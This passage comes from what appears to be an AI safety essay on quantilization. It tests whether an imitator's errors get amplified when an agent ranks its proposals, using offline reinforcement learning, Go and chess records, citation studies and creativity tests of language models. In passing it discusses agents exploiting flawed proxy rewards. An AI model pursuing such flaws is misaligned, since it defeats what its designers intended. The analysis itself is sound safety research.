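The hopper experiment also shows that whether an action counts as invented depends on how finely one describes actions. The players used keys that pushed each of three joints backwards, forwards or not at all. The imitator predicted the probability of each option and applied the average, so its forces were usually ones the players could not apply. Strictly speaking, nearly all its individual movements were invented, yet it still hopped well enough for quantilization to help. For continuous movements, a useful definition of an invented action has to allow small differences from what the players did.

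### Ranking what an imitator proposes

Offline reinforcement learning gives a better test of the third link. An agent learns from a fixed log of past actions and rewards and can't try out actions itself. One common approach is to train an imitator on the log, sample N candidate actions from it, and take the candidate with the highest estimated value. Developers also use this best-of-many sampling with language models. It can't choose an action more than N times as often as the imitator does, so N has the same role as 1/q.

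The score also comes from the log. A *value estimate* is a model's prediction of the total future reward after a given action in a given situation. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018), explain that when the log doesn't contain the action, no data corrects the estimate, and training then uses it as a target for other estimates. They call the resulting mistake *extrapolation error*.

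The imitator can thus propose an action that the demonstrator never takes, which does the most damage when the value estimate for that action is also wrong. If the estimate were right, the ranking would discard the action whenever it was bad. Value estimates are least reliable on actions outside the log, such as these invented ones, so the scores of invented actions are likely to vary widely. This is a reason to expect the third link to hold in offline learning even if the true reward is well designed.

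Fujimoto and colleagues responded with Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), which samples candidate actions from an imitator, uses a second network to adjust each one slightly, and takes the candidate with the highest estimated value. BCQ was an early success, but a later comparison, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), found that when all the data came from a single policy (a rule for choosing actions), the existing offline algorithms failed to outperform that policy. This may be because a single policy varies its actions too little for selection to find much better ones.

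Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu (2020) removed BCQ's adjusting network in *EMaQ*, so the agent takes only actions the imitator proposed. When the imitator proposes a single action (N = 1), the method only imitates. They prove that if the values are exact, increasing N never makes the policy worse, and that as N grows the policy approaches the best one within the imitator's range.

When the value estimates are inexact, both kinds of error grow with N. Suppose 2 per cent of the imitator's proposals are invented. Suppose, as a separate problem, that all the candidates are equally good and the value estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1.

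| Candidates N | Chance that at least one is invented | Average overestimate of the chosen one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 1.2 |
| 25 | 40% | 2.0 |
| 100 | 87% | 2.5 |
| 400 | 99.97% | 3.0 |

The middle column is also the error share if invented actions always look best. The last column would be the same if the candidates came from the demonstrator instead of the imitator, because taking the highest of many noisy estimates favors the ones that are too high. During training, these overestimates feed into the targets for earlier steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a constant excess of 0.1 at every step adds up to about 10.

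Ghasemipour and colleagues tested values of N from 5 to 400 on simulated walking and hopping robots. The logs came from other programs, such as random or half-trained agents, and each program supplied a million recorded steps. In some settings, performance rose with N, as the theory predicts. On logs that mixed a half-trained agent with a fully trained one, small values of N did well and larger ones tended to do worse. In other settings, the results were erratic.

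They suggest that errors remaining in the value estimates cause the downward trend. The last column of the table shows how that could happen with a perfect imitator, so the trend alone is not evidence that the imitator's errors are concentrated among the best-scoring actions.

The same experiments are evidence against the first link in these tasks. In most of them, five candidates were enough to improve greatly on the imitator, and often enough to match or exceed earlier methods. For one log of random behavior from a simulated running robot, choosing the best of five random actions at each step raised the total reward from 0 to 2,000. Good actions can't be very rare in a log if one in five is often much better than the average. In other tasks the best number of candidates was larger, such as 8 for two of three kitchen tasks with a robot arm and 100 for a small maze. In medium and large mazes,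 the method failed with every number of candidates tried.

Mild selection also compounds here, because choosing the best of five actions at each of 1,000 steps can produce a sequence that the demonstrator would practically never produce. The gain on the random log depends on this compounding, since random actions at every step make no progress.

### Imitators that look equally good until something selects from them

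Ghasemipour and colleagues also compared two kinds of imitator. The first, used in earlier methods, was a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to compress each action into a short code and reconstruct the action from it. It proposes a new action by drawing a code from a simple fixed distribution and decoding it. The codes of real actions don't usually follow that distribution, so some draws are codes that no real action produces. The second was an autoregressive model, which chooses the components of an action one at a time, each depending on the ones before.

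The imitators performed almost identically when each acted on its own, so testing them this way would have given no reason to prefer either one. But when the agent selected among their proposals, the VAE did much worse. In most settings it performed worse than the published results of an earlier method, and it never improved steadily as N increased.

This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that selection can amplify an imitator's errors, because only the imitator was changed. But it doesn't isolate the third link, because the value estimates are trained on targets based on the imitator's proposals, so a poor imitator also makes the scores that rank those proposals less accurate. Comparing the two imitators with one fixed set of value estimates would separate the effects. Ghasemipour and colleagues also judge the methods by total reward, which doesn't measure how often the selected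 action was one the imitator had invented.

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning via High-Fidelity Generative Behavior Modeling*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2022) introduced Selecting from Behavior Candidates (SfBC). Their imitator is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps until an action remains. The agent samples candidate actions from the imitator and picks one with probability proportional to exp(αQ), where Q is the action's estimated value. When α = 0, the agent purely imitates, and when α is large, it almost always takes the candidate with the highest estimate.

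They argue that an imitator can cause two problems for a selector. If it proposes actions outside the data, the value estimates for them are unreliable. If it misses actions inside the data, the agent has fewer good options. To show the first problem, they built a task in which a car starts in the middle of a track and earns the same reward for reaching either end in time. The best throttle is always full left or full right, and about half the recorded trajectories end on each side. A model that can represent only one peak, such as a normal distribution, fits this data by putting the peak near the center, so the car hardly moves, which never happens in the data.

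The choices in this example are common. The imitator fails because of limits on what it can represent, so a larger log with the same balance would not help. Large errors occur here without rare actions, so the second link holds only in part. When Chen and colleagues removed all the trajectories that ended on the left, nearly every method solved the task, even though the log was smaller.

The invented action in this task, a throttle near zero, also scores badly, so an accurate ranking would eliminate it as long as the imitator sometimes proposed a good action too. BCQ, which ranks candidates from an imitator, scored 88 out of 100, the best of the earlier methods. This is consistent with the idea that selection can remove an imitator's errors, but does not establish this, because the methods differ in many other ways.

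Comparing the car with maze tasks helps separate errors in the imitator from errors in the value estimates. In the mazes, a simulated four-legged robot has to reach a goal, and the log contains no purposeful route to it. The agent therefore has to join pieces of different trajectories, which requires good value estimates over long distances. SfBC improves these estimates by planning along the recorded trajectories, which reduces how often training relies on estimates for unseen actions. An earlier method, VEM, uses similar planning but with a policy that can represent only one peak.

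| Task | SfBC | VEM | BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, first log | 81 | 78 | 0 |
| Medium maze, second log | 82 | 77 | 0 |
| Large maze, first log | 59 | 57 | 7 |
| Large maze, second log | 46 | 58 | 2 |
| Car with two good directions | 100 | 0 | 88 |
| Car with one good direction | 100 | 100 | 100 |

VEM does about as well as SfBC in the mazes but fails completely on the two-way car task. BCQ has the opposite pattern. Better value estimates appear to matter most in the mazes, while a better imitator appears to matter most in the two-way car task. A failure in offline learning is therefore weak evidence about the imitator unless we know whether the task depends more on the value estimates or the imitator.

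Chen and colleagues also replaced the diffusion model with a normal distribution and with a VAE, keeping the rest of the training method the same. The diffusion model did clearly better in most experiments, especially on logs that mixed several kinds of behavior. Across the standard walking tasks, though, SfBC averaged 75.6, against 76.9 for the best earlier method. They attribute the modest gains to the benchmark, whose tasks rarely have several different good solutions.

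These experiments date from 2018 to 2022, and most of the demonstrators were programs acting on simulated robots. They show how imitator errors and selection can interact, but provide little evidence of how large the effect is for current models of human behavior. When the demonstrator is a program, an experimenter can calculate its true probability for any action, and so could measure the error share directly instead of inferring it from rewards.

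### Imitators that become too certain

Cohen's imitator and the VAE both give some probability to actions that the demonstrator would never take. An imitator can also make the opposite mistake of being far too certain of one action. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found this in a common type of imitator for robot control. Their agents did practice in the simulated environment, with a KL penalty for departing from an imitator of expert demonstrations.

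For each situation, the imitator outputs a normal distribution over actions, with a mean and a variance. The variance should be small near the expert's demonstrations and large in unfamiliar situations. Rudner and colleagues found that it was fairly small near the demonstrations and collapsed almost to zero elsewhere. It also kept falling during training. The training loss covers only situations in the demonstrations, so it doesn't reward the network for being uncertain in others.

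When the variance is tiny, even a small departure from the imitator produces a large KL divergence. If the agent and the imitator have the same variance σ² and their means differ by δ, the KL divergence is δ²/(2σ²). For a difference of 0.2, this is 2 nats when the variance is 0.01 and 20 nats when it is 0.001. A single 20-nat action would use up the whole KL budget of the more heavily optimized teacher in the Mixtral experiment.

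Rudner and colleagues isolated the effect by holding the imitator's mean fixed and changing only its variance. In one test, the mean alone reached 60 per cent of the best possible performance. As they lowered the variance from 0.01 to 0.001, the KL penalty and the training updates grew enormously, and the agent learned more slowly or not at all. In another test, a simulated hand had to open a door, and the mean alone succeeded about 80 per cent of the time. With variances from neural networks, the trained agent succeeded at most 20 per cent of the time, worse than the imitator it started from. Neither setting a minimum variance nor averaging over several networks solved the problem.

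A collapsed imitator would make a quantilizer fail differently than in the five-action example. In an unfamiliar situation, the candidates would all be nearly the same, so ranking them would change little. If that shared action were wrong, the quantilizer would take it at any moderate q, however badly it scored. This supports the second link, because the imitator is most wrong where it has the least data, but the errors would appear even without selection. In the error-share formula, d is close to 1 in those situations before any ranking.

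The collapse also limits how far the Bayesian theorem carries over to trained networks. The theorem relies on an imitator that gives many possible actions substantial probability in new situations. These networks gave nearly all of them very little, so an agent with a KL budget would have had little freedom to seek reward there. Mixtral, by contrast, gave silence enough probability that an agent could choose it with a KL budget of 20 nats. Different kinds of network extrapolate differently, so an imitator's behavior far from its data depends partly on its designers' choices.

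Rudner and colleagues replaced the neural network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. They wanted the agent to stay near the expert where the expert's behavior was known and to explore elsewhere. With this change, the door-opening agent succeeded almost every time. On a simulated running robot, one demonstration of 1,000 steps worked as well as fifteen.

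That freedom helps when the reward matches what the designers want, as it did when the reward depended on whether a hand opened the door. When the proxy is flawed, an imitator with a wide distribution in unfamiliar situations lets an agent pursue the flaw with little penalty.

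## Are the best human actions the rare ones? Records from Go, chess and science

Most of the robot experiments used logs produced by other programs, so we can learn little about people from them. The first step in the argument is that the best human actions are rare. Testing this requires records of many human decisions and a judge that is better at the task than the people who made them, and both are available for Go and chess.

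### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program that Google's DeepMind laboratory built to play the board game Go, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo won the second game. In its account of the match, Google put the chance of a human playing AlphaGo's 37th move in that game at 1 in 10,000.

According to Google DeepMind, AlphaGo first learned how people play from thousands of expert games, then improved by playing against versions of itself. The figure of 1 in 10,000 presumably comes from a network trained in the first stage, which would make it an imitator's estimate.

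Move 37 shows that a strong action can be improbable, but not that the imitator's estimate of its probability was wrong. The network's estimate that about one expert in 10,000 would have played there may have been accurate, and a single move isn't enough evidence to tell.

Google gives the same figure, 1 in 10,000, for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which he won. A person playing such a move is less surprising than it sounds. About 280 points on the board are still empty at that stage. If 250 of them had a probability of 1 in 10,000 each, a human would choose one of them in about one position in forty, or about five times in a 200-move game. Most of those moves would go unnoticed. Moves 37 and 78 are famous because they were strong, so we can't use them to estimate how often an improbable move is good.

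Even with a perfect model of human play, a quantilizer at q = 0.01 would have played move 37 at most 1 per cent of the time. To play it reliably, the quantilizer would have needed a q of about 1 in 10,000. At that q, actions invented by even a very accurate imitator could fill the whole selection.

### Seventy years of professional Go

Grading every move avoids the bias of picking only famous ones. Shin, Kim and colleagues graded more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021, covering the first 60 moves of each game (*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, 2023).

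They measured the quality of each move with KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human. For each position, KataGo chose its own move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the player's. The quality of the player's move is 100 per cent minus the difference between the two estimates. For example, if KataGo estimates a 55 per cent chance of winning after its own move and 52 per cent after the player's, the player's move scores 97.

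Shin and colleagues defined the novel move in a game as the first one that creates a sequence of moves found in no earlier game in the database. If a game's first nine moves match an earlier game but its first ten match none, the tenth move is the novel one. More than half of all novel moves came before move 10, and 99 per cent of opening sequences were new by move 21.

They then compared the quality of novel and familiar moves, allowing for differences between players and between stages of the game. The dividing line was the arrival of superhuman programs in 2016 and 2017. Measured against familiar moves from before that date, the differences in percentage points of winning chance were:

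| | Familiar moves | Novel moves | Novel minus familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before superhuman programs | 0 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| After superhuman programs | +0.60 | +0.50 | −0.09 |

Before 2016, professionals lost about 0.6 points on average by leaving the known sequences. Afterwards, novel moves improved almost twice as much as familiar ones but remained slightly worse. The usual summary, that novelty became associated with better decisions, describes the narrowing of this gap, since novel moves were never better than familiar ones on average.

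About 40 per cent of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice, so professionals often play the best available move in the opening. This contradicts the first link for single moves, but not for whole openings. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, and if each move had an independent 40 per cent chance of matching, all 30 would match less than once in 800 billion games.

Other results from the same records support the first link. The quality of professional play changed comparatively little between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply. Better moves had been available throughout, but generations of full-time players had either not found or not trusted them. An imitator trained on games up to 2015 would have given many of these moves little probability.

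The improvement came from more than memorizing the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues found that quality also rose among moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and among moves 21 to 50, by which point nearly every game is new. The rise in novelty was about the same after they added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the older records, so that copied sequences would no longer count as new. Human records change as people learn from machines, so how an imitator of professional Go plays depends on the years its data come from.

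The study's measures limit what we can conclude from it about an imitator. A sequence can be new because of an ordinary move, or because two familiar moves came in the opposite order, and an imitator that has learned the patterns of the game would give neither a low probability. The quality score also has a ceiling, because any move KataGo would have played scores 100, whether it is a routine reply or as unexpected as AlphaGo's 37th. About 40 per cent of all moves get that score, so it can't separate the brilliant ones from the obvious ones. And because the study compares averages, novel moves could still make up a large share of the moves that gained the most over normal play.

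Using KataGo to judge moves also complicates the comparison over time, because professionals have studied with similar programs since 2017. Where KataGo and those programs overrate the same moves, players who adopt those moves will seem to have improved.

### How often chess players find the best move

Chess has far larger records and a wider range of players. By 2020, people had played more than a billion games on the website Lichess, which gives every player a rating that rises with wins and falls with losses. The average rating was about 1,500.

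McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, used these games to train Maia, a set of nine networks that predict the next human move. Each network learned from 12 million games between players in one rating band, with the bands running from 1100 to 1900. They tested the networks on other games, leaving out the first ten moves, which players often know by heart, and moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock. Maia's most likely move matched the player's move between 46 and 53 per cent of the time.

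They also tested engines that try to win instead of to imitate. Stockfish is the strongest conventional chess engine, and Leela is an open-source version of DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself. How often an engine's choice matches a player's shows how often players find moves that a superhuman judge considers best. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, repeated the comparison with a successor to Maia, a single network that takes the ratings of both players as input:

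| Share of human moves matched | Ratings up to 1600 | 1600 to 2000 | Over 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, searching 15 moves deep | 36.9% | 39.8% | 44.6% |
| Leela, strongest version | 40.0% | 44.3% | 47.8% |
| Maia-2 | 51.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |

Even fairly weak players choose Stockfish's move more than a third of the time, and the share rises steadily with skill. These figures probably understate how often people play well, because superhuman engines also disagree with one another. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that Stockfish and the strongest Leela chose the same move in only 47 per cent of positions, and that Stockfish searching 11 moves deep agreed with Stockfish searching 15 deep in 69 per cent. Many positions have several moves of about equal strength, so an engine's choice among them is partly arbitrary.

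A quantilizer built on human chess could therefore play well with a moderate q in many positions. How many depends on how much people's chance of finding the best move varies between positions, which the averages hide. If people found the best move 40 per cent of the time in every position, the best of five samples from a perfect imitator would be that move 92 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that people find it 79 per cent of the time in easy positions and 1 per cent in hard ones, with equal numbers of each. The average is still 40 per cent, but the best of five samples is the best move only 52 per cent of the time overall and 5 per cent of the time in hard positions. The first link can therefore hold in exactly the positions where a stronger player would be most useful.

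McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg measured how much better the best move was than the second best in real chess positions, and found that all the models predicted human moves more accurately as this gap widened. They explain that when only one move is good, it is often obvious, such as recapturing a piece.

The exceptions are the moves that people admire. *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess* (2024) describes a classifier that predicts which moves chess players will call brilliant by comparing a strong engine's analysis of each move with that of an engine using Maia's networks. When the experimenters lowered the Maia engine's estimate of the chance of winning after a move, the classifier rated the move as slightly more likely to be brilliant, with an average increase of about 0.026 in its output over 4,057 moves. This fits the idea that a brilliant move is one whose strength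 a typical player would miss. But the test changed the Maia engine's evaluation of the move, not the probability of a human playing it, so it is only indirect evidence that brilliant moves are rare.

### Are good moves easier to predict than blunders?

Models that imitate human chess players tend to predict good moves more accurately than bad ones, the opposite of what we would expect if imitators were least accurate where utility is high. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg graded each human move by how much it reduced the player's chance of winning, and found that the models' accuracy tended to be higher for better moves. Tang and colleagues found the same for Maia-2 and its predecessors. They explain that people try to avoid mistakes, so good moves are more predictable than bad ones, which can be more random.

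This apparent reversal of the claimed correlation is only partly real. Suppose a position has one good move, which people play 70 per cent of the time, and thirty poor moves, which they play 1 per cent of the time each. An imitator that knows these probabilities exactly will always name the good move as the most likely. Its accuracy is therefore 100 per cent when the player chooses the good move and zero when the player chooses any other, even though the relative error in its probabilities is zero for every move.

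Accuracy by move quality thus depends on both how human choices are distributed and how well the model has learned that distribution. It is good evidence against the first link, because it shows that players' good moves tend to be their common ones. It is much weaker evidence about the second and third links, which concern errors in the probabilities.

Tang and colleagues came closer to measuring those errors by comparing the probabilities that two models gave to the move the player actually made. Maia-2 generally gave that move a higher probability than the earlier Maia for 1900-rated players did, and the gap was larger for blunders, which cost at least 10 points of winning chance, than for the best moves. Some of the apparent randomness in human mistakes was therefore a failure of the older model. If the older model's errors were larger on blunders, ranking its moves by the chance of winning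 would have discarded many of those errors, as happens in the five-action example when E scores worst.

A direct test would check calibration separately for good and bad moves. It would take every move to which a model gives a probability of about one in a thousand and use an engine to divide them into strong and weak ones. If the model is calibrated, players should have made about 1,000 of every million strong moves in this group. If they made only 500, the model overrates rare strong moves by a factor of two, and a quantilizer based on it would too. Maia-2's training set alone contains 9.1 billion positions, so the count could be precise even for much rarer moves.

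Go also has a suitable model. *Matilda* (2026), a paper on combining game search with models of human play, mentions a KataGo network that imitates human moves for a given playing strength and era. Running such a network on the records that Shin and colleagues used could show whether imitators overrated or underrated strong, rare moves before 2016.

### Stronger and weaker demonstrators

The rarity of good actions depends on who is acting. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, collected more than a million chess positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder when told the player has a low rating and the best move when told the rating is high. In these positions, Maia-2's top prediction was the best move 14 per cent of the time for ratings below 1200, 62 per cent for ratings between 1400 and 1599, and 89 per cent for ratings between 1800 and 1999.

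The positions were chosen for this pattern, so the trend is expected, but its size is informative. The same move can be rare in records of beginners' games and the usual choice in records of experts' games. For a quantilizer, better demonstrators can therefore partly substitute for a smaller q. The percentages are Maia-2's predictions of players' moves, not counts of the moves they played.

Jiao and colleagues also tested whether Maia-2 still encodes chess knowledge when it imitates a beginner. They trained simple classifiers to read 172 chess concepts, such as whether a piece is under threat, from the network's internal states, and these were about 96 per cent accurate at every skill setting. Retraining only the network's last layer raised best-move accuracy at the lowest setting from 14 to 83 per cent. The network therefore contained the information needed for strong play even when it predicted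 weak moves.

That suggests one way an imitator's errors could score higher than the demonstrator's actions. When a model trained on players of all levels imitates a beginner, expert games might still influence it, so that it gives 1 per cent probability to a strong move that beginners find one time in a thousand. A quantilizer would select such moves because they are good, and would play less like a beginner than the base distribution was supposed to guarantee. Jiao and colleagues did not test for this. Their retrained layer shows what can be recovered from the network, but not how much probability the original gave to strong moves.

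Very strong players are hard to imitate for a different reason. Tang and colleagues put everyone rated 2000 or above into a single category, and say that the best players remain difficult to model because of the complexity and depth of their moves. Later work suggests that some of this difficulty lay in the models. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which *Matilda* calls the most accurate predictor of human moves so far. On a common set of about 884,000 positions from blitz games, Maia-3 predicted the player's move 57.1 per cent of the time, compared with 52.0 per cent for Maia-2 and 55.9 per cent for the best earlier system.

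Monroe and colleagues report that Maia-3's advantage over older imitators grows with the player's rating. The older imitators therefore had more room to improve on strong players than on weak ones, which mildly supports the second link across players, though not within a position. Two changes probably helped. Monroe and colleagues resampled the training games to give every rating level equal weight, since most Lichess games come from the middle of the range. They also gave the network the seven previous positions, which reveal the plans a player is following. Maia-2 received only the current position, on the theory that it contains everything a player needs.

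### What games leave out

In both games the grade is the chance of winning, which players also try to increase, so the exponential model of choice predicts that good actions will be common. If someone graded chess moves by the number of pieces captured, the top-ranked moves would include captures that lose the game, and strong players would avoid them. We can't learn from chess records how often people take the actions that a badly written score would rank first unless someone regrades the moves with such a score.

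The rules also limit what an imitator can get wrong. Monroe and colleagues use 20 as a conservative estimate of the average number of legal moves in a chess position. A program can list them all and set the probability of every illegal move to zero. No one can list every possible business plan or reply to a letter, and most of them have never occurred to anybody. Chess players have also had centuries to find good moves and pass them on, so the first link is less likely to hold in chess than in a task that people have only just begun.

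### Unusual combinations in science

Scientific research has no list of legal moves and no judge that is reliably better than the researchers. The usual substitute for a grade is a paper's citation count, which depends on the size of the field, the authors' fame and what is in fashion, as well as the paper's quality.

*Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013) is the best-known study of rarity and success in science. It covers 17.9 million papers and treats each paper's reference list as a set of pairs of journals. It compares how often each pair actually appears with how often it would appear if citations were shuffled at random. Pairs that appear much more often than chance are conventional, and those that appear less often are atypical. Each paper has two scores, one for its typical pair and one for the most unusual tenth of its pairs. A hit is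 a paper in the top 5 per cent by citations.

Papers that combined a very conventional core with a few atypical pairs of sources were hits about 9 per cent of the time, nearly twice the average rate. Papers with only one of these features did about as well as the average paper, and those with neither were hits about 2 per cent of the time. Most parts of the most successful papers would therefore be common for an imitator, and only the combination would be rare, as in the ten-step errand.

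Other papers have challenged this result. Boyack and Klavans (2014) argue in *Atypical Combinations Are Confounded by Disciplinary Effects* that differences between fields distort the comparison, because fields vary both in how they cite and in which journals they combine. Fontana, Iori and colleagues (2020) question in *New and Atypical Combinations* whether measures of this kind can separate novelty from interdisciplinary work. A reference list is also a rough guide to a paper's ideas, since authors can cite an odd pair of journals for trivial reasons.

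*Bias against Novelty in Science* by Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) uses a stricter definition, counting pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Highly novel papers had more variable citation counts than other papers. They were more likely to be among the top 1 per cent most cited over a long period, but less likely to be among the most cited in the first few years. As with the invented actions with the wider spread, the advantage of novel papers is in the upper tail. A quantilizer that ranked research plans using early citations as its proxy would tend to pass over the novel ones, while one that used citations after fifteen years would favour them.

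All of these studies count published papers, so they omit projects that failed or that referees rejected. If unusual projects fail more often than ordinary ones, the records make rare choices look better than they were for the people who made them.

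## How well language models reproduce the rare end of human output

A quantilizer built today would probably use a language model as its base distribution, because no other kind of imitator has learned from such a wide range of human output. Nobody can look up how often people would write a given essay or propose a given product, so researchers give people and models the same task and compare how often each reaches a high score.

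Developers train a *base model* only to predict text, so it is an imitator in the sense used so far. They turn it into a *chat model* by training it on examples of good answers (*instruction tuning*) and usually by reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated answers more likely. A chat model is therefore no longer a plain imitator. It differs from people both because it predicts them imperfectly and because its developers have selected for high scores. Most comparisons with people use chat models, which follow instructions more reliably.

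### Lists of unrelated words

The largest comparisons use the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. A program scores each list by the distance between the words' meanings, estimated from large amounts of text. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "rosemary" and "prickle", which are further apart than "shoes" and "soccer".

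Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, compared 100,000 people with chat models released between 2023 and mid-2025, taking 500 lists from each model. Several models outscored the average person, but no model's average reached the average of the better-scoring half of people. The researchers conclude that a gap persists at the highest levels.

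A perfect imitator would also fail this test, because its average would equal the average of all the people, which is always below the average of the better half (by about 0.8 standard deviations if the scores are normally distributed). The result shows that no model's typical list was much better than a typical person's, but it doesn't show how often the models produce exceptional lists.

A fairer test is to compare how many people and how many model outputs pass the same high score. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, give an average of 78.4 for people, with a standard deviation of 6.4, and an average of 81.1 for 2,082 lists from 55 chat models, with a standard deviation of 3.0. If both sets of scores were normally distributed, the shares above various scores would be:

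| Score above | People | Chat models | Models ÷ people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 83.5 | 21% | 21% | 1.0 |
| 86 | 12% | 5% | 0.4 |
| 90 | 3.5% | 0.15% | 0.04 |

The models are ahead of people up to about the top fifth, and far behind within it. This comparison is rough because Schapiro and colleagues averaged three scoring methods for the models but had only one for the people, and averaging narrows the spread of scores.

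Another large study found a similar pattern. Wang, Huang and colleagues released it as a preprint, *A preliminary, large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential* (2024), and *Nature Human Behaviour* later published it as *Human versus Machine Creativity* (Shen and Uzzi, 2026). HKU Bulletin's *Beating the Bot* (2026) reports that 10,000 people and 200,000 model responses both averaged about 79, but the people's scores ran from around 35 to 95 and the models' from 70 to 85. With a standard deviation of 6.5, about 18 per cent of people would score above 85. A quantilizer that used such a model as its base could hardly ever pick a list scoring above 85, whatever its q.

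Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, reported percentiles for another common test, which asks for unusual uses of everyday objects. Responses from 14 chat models beat about 71 per cent of people on average, but only 3 of 1,061 responses (0.28 per cent) reached the level of the top tenth of people. Compared with the 10 per cent expected if the models matched people, that is a relative error of about −97 per cent. But the comparison group had only 151 people, so the threshold for the top tenth depends on about fifteen of them.

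The same models did reach the human upper tail on the word-list task, where their lists ranged from below the 1st percentile to above the 99th. Results on that task also vary between versions and settings. Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 beat 96 per cent of people when it always chose the most likely next word. Its successor GPT-4o averaged the 43rd percentile in tests by Haase and colleagues. Larger models tend to score higher, but Zhuo and colleagues found diminishing returns across 35 models. They compared averages, so their results don't show whether size helps at the top.

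Chat models also repeat themselves in ways that people don't. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found the word "microscope" in 70 per cent of GPT-4's lists. The most common word in the human lists was "car", at 1.4 per cent, so GPT-4 used "microscope" at least fifty times as often as people did. GPT-5.4, the highest-scoring of Schapiro and colleagues' 55 models, put "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists. These overused words help the score, as the third link requires. But a person might write these lists, and they score no higher than many human lists.

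A simple program can also exploit the test. Schapiro and colleagues wrote one that starts from a random noun and keeps adding the word furthest in meaning from those already chosen. Its lists averaged 94.1, a score that fewer than 1 per cent of people would reach on the figures above. If an imitator wrote such lists even occasionally, a quantilizer with a small q would mostly choose those. The chat models' scores vary little, which suggests that they rarely write such lists.

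### Product ideas and other tests where models lead

Chat models can have a heavier upper tail than humans when the score measures what people like. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4's ideas for new products for students with ideas from people taking a product design course. Potential customers rated how likely they were to buy each product. GPT-4's ideas were seven times as likely to be in the top 10 per cent. If each side had supplied half the ideas, 17.5 per cent of GPT-4's ideas and 2.5 per cent of the human ones would be in that group. Rewriting the human ideas in GPT-4's style barely changed their ratings, so more persuasive wording did not explain the difference. But GPT-4's ideas were somewhat less novel and much more similar to one another.

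Whether the gap between GPT-4's proposals and the students' counts as an imitation error depends on who the demonstrator is. GPT-4 learned from text that includes product catalogs, so it may match what product designers in general would propose while far exceeding what students would. A quantilizer built on GPT-4 would have no guarantee relative to the students.

In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026), teams of models produced all 60 of the ideas that ranked in the top ten for creativity on the study's tasks. In *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (2026), when people were told to start from a user's need, the most original tenth of their ideas were less original than the models' most original tenth. When people were told to borrow from an unrelated field, they matched the models on originality, but raters found their ideas much less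 useful.

The earlier tests give higher scores to answers further from the usual one, while scores on these tests depend partly on whether people approve of the answer. Chat training makes approved answers more likely, so it could plausibly produce more very high scores on these tests and fewer on the earlier ones.

### What the further training changes

Comparing a base model with its own chat version separates the effects of imitation from those of later training. Schapiro and colleagues did this for five models, collecting 40 word lists from each version. Out of a possible 400 different words, the base models used 296 on average and the chat versions used 97. One small model, Llama 3.2 3B, dropped from 341 words to 13. The average score rose from 77.4 for the base models, which was close to the human average, to 81.4 for the chat versions. The chat models' narrow range of words therefore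 comes mostly from the later training.

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports the same loss of variety in replies to Reddit conversations. In every pair of models, the base version's replies differed more from one another than the instruction-tuned version's.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) measured the *precision* of model-written short stories (how closely they resemble human ones) separately from their *recall* (how much of the range of human stories they cover). Instruction tuning raised precision and lowered recall. In the terms used here, it seems to reduce the share of invented actions but leave out more of what people do. Omissions harm a quantilizer less than invented actions do, so a chat model might be the safer base distribution if its developers' idea of a good answer were the only thing that had changed.

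### Simulated survey respondents

Researchers also ask language models to answer surveys in the role of particular people. Surveys give a cleaner test of rare answers because each question has a short list of options and records show how many people chose each one. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that simulated samples can match the average human answer but vary less than human answers do.

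In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), the simulated answers put 22 candidate questions in roughly the right order by average response, with a rank correlation of 0.71. But the simulated respondents agreed with one another more than people do. After fine-tuning on an earlier round of the survey, the model learned which questions people disagree about most but still underestimated how much they disagree.

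A modest error in spread can cause a very large relative error on rare answers. Suppose people's opinions are normally distributed, and a model gets the average right but has half the standard deviation. Opinions at least one human standard deviation above the average are then about 7 times too rare in the model's answers. Opinions at least two standard deviations above are about 700 times too rare, since 2.3 per cent of people hold them but only 0.003 per cent of the model's answers express them. This illustrates the second link, that relative error grows with rarity.

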